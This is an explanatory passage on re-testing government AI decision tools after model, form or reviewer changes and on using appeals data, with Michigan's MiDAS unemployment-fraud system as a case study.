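An approval should lapse when the evidence behind it no longer describes the system in use. OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a *significant modification*, which it defines as a change to the AI or its context that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency often can't tell whether a change meets this definition until it reruns the tests. Kupor's template for federal hiring is easier to apply because the agency promises to revisit its decision after any material change to the tool, criteria, workflow or context.

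The most common reason to re-test will probably be a new model version. The office should run the old test files through both versions and compare the results person by person. Each version might wrongly reject 9 of 200 eligible applicants, with only 3 people rejected by both. The new version would then reject 6 people whom the old one passed, even though the total is the same, and someone should find out what those 6 have in common.

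Changes to the application form or applicant pool can do as much damage as changes to the software. For example, only 10 of the 200 eligible applicants in the scholarship test sent scanned transcripts, which the software handled badly. If 40 of every 200 sent scans and the software still judged them on its own, it would wrongly reject about 20 of the 200 instead of 9. The office can watch for such changes by counting file types, languages and missing fields each month, which requires no labelled files.

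Reviewers' performance can also decline, so the office should repeat the seeded-error test regularly. Small tests are noisy. If reviewers caught 84 of 100 errors before launch and 42 of 60 in a later test, the fall from 84 to 70 percent is barely statistically significant. The office should still act on it, because waiting for stronger evidence would leave applicants with a weaker check in the meantime.

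Appeals are another source of data on errors. Suppose an agency hears 20 appeals a month, and normally two succeed. If nothing has changed, six or more will succeed in only about one month in 90, so it would be sensible to suspend the software and investigate when that happens. Staff should record why each appeal succeeded, since a claimant who wins by sending in a missing payslip doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the software. A low number of successful appeals is much weaker evidence that the software is working properly, because many people with good cases never appeal.

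### MiDAS and the missing appeals

In Michigan, people accused of unemployment fraud had 30 days to protest. Claimants who later sued said that MiDAS had sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, then treated a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Some learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or part of their wages, after the time to appeal had run out. A low number of appeals could therefore reflect poor notification, and would be weak evidence that the agency's fraud findings were accurate.

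The 93 percent error rate came to light only when the state re-examined 22,000 old fraud determinations, whether or not anyone had appealed. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the state eventually reviewed 40,195 determinations that the software had made alone and found 85 percent of them wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, 44 percent were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors they prevented.

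The agency could have discovered a problem of this size by checking a tiny sample. If an examiner had reviewed 20 of those first 22,000 determinations at random, she would probably have found 18 or 19 false accusations. At an hour a file, the review would have taken half a week, and the agency could have done it in the system's first month. It could also have held back penalties and collection until an examiner had confirmed the fraud, so that people who appealed could do so before losing any money.
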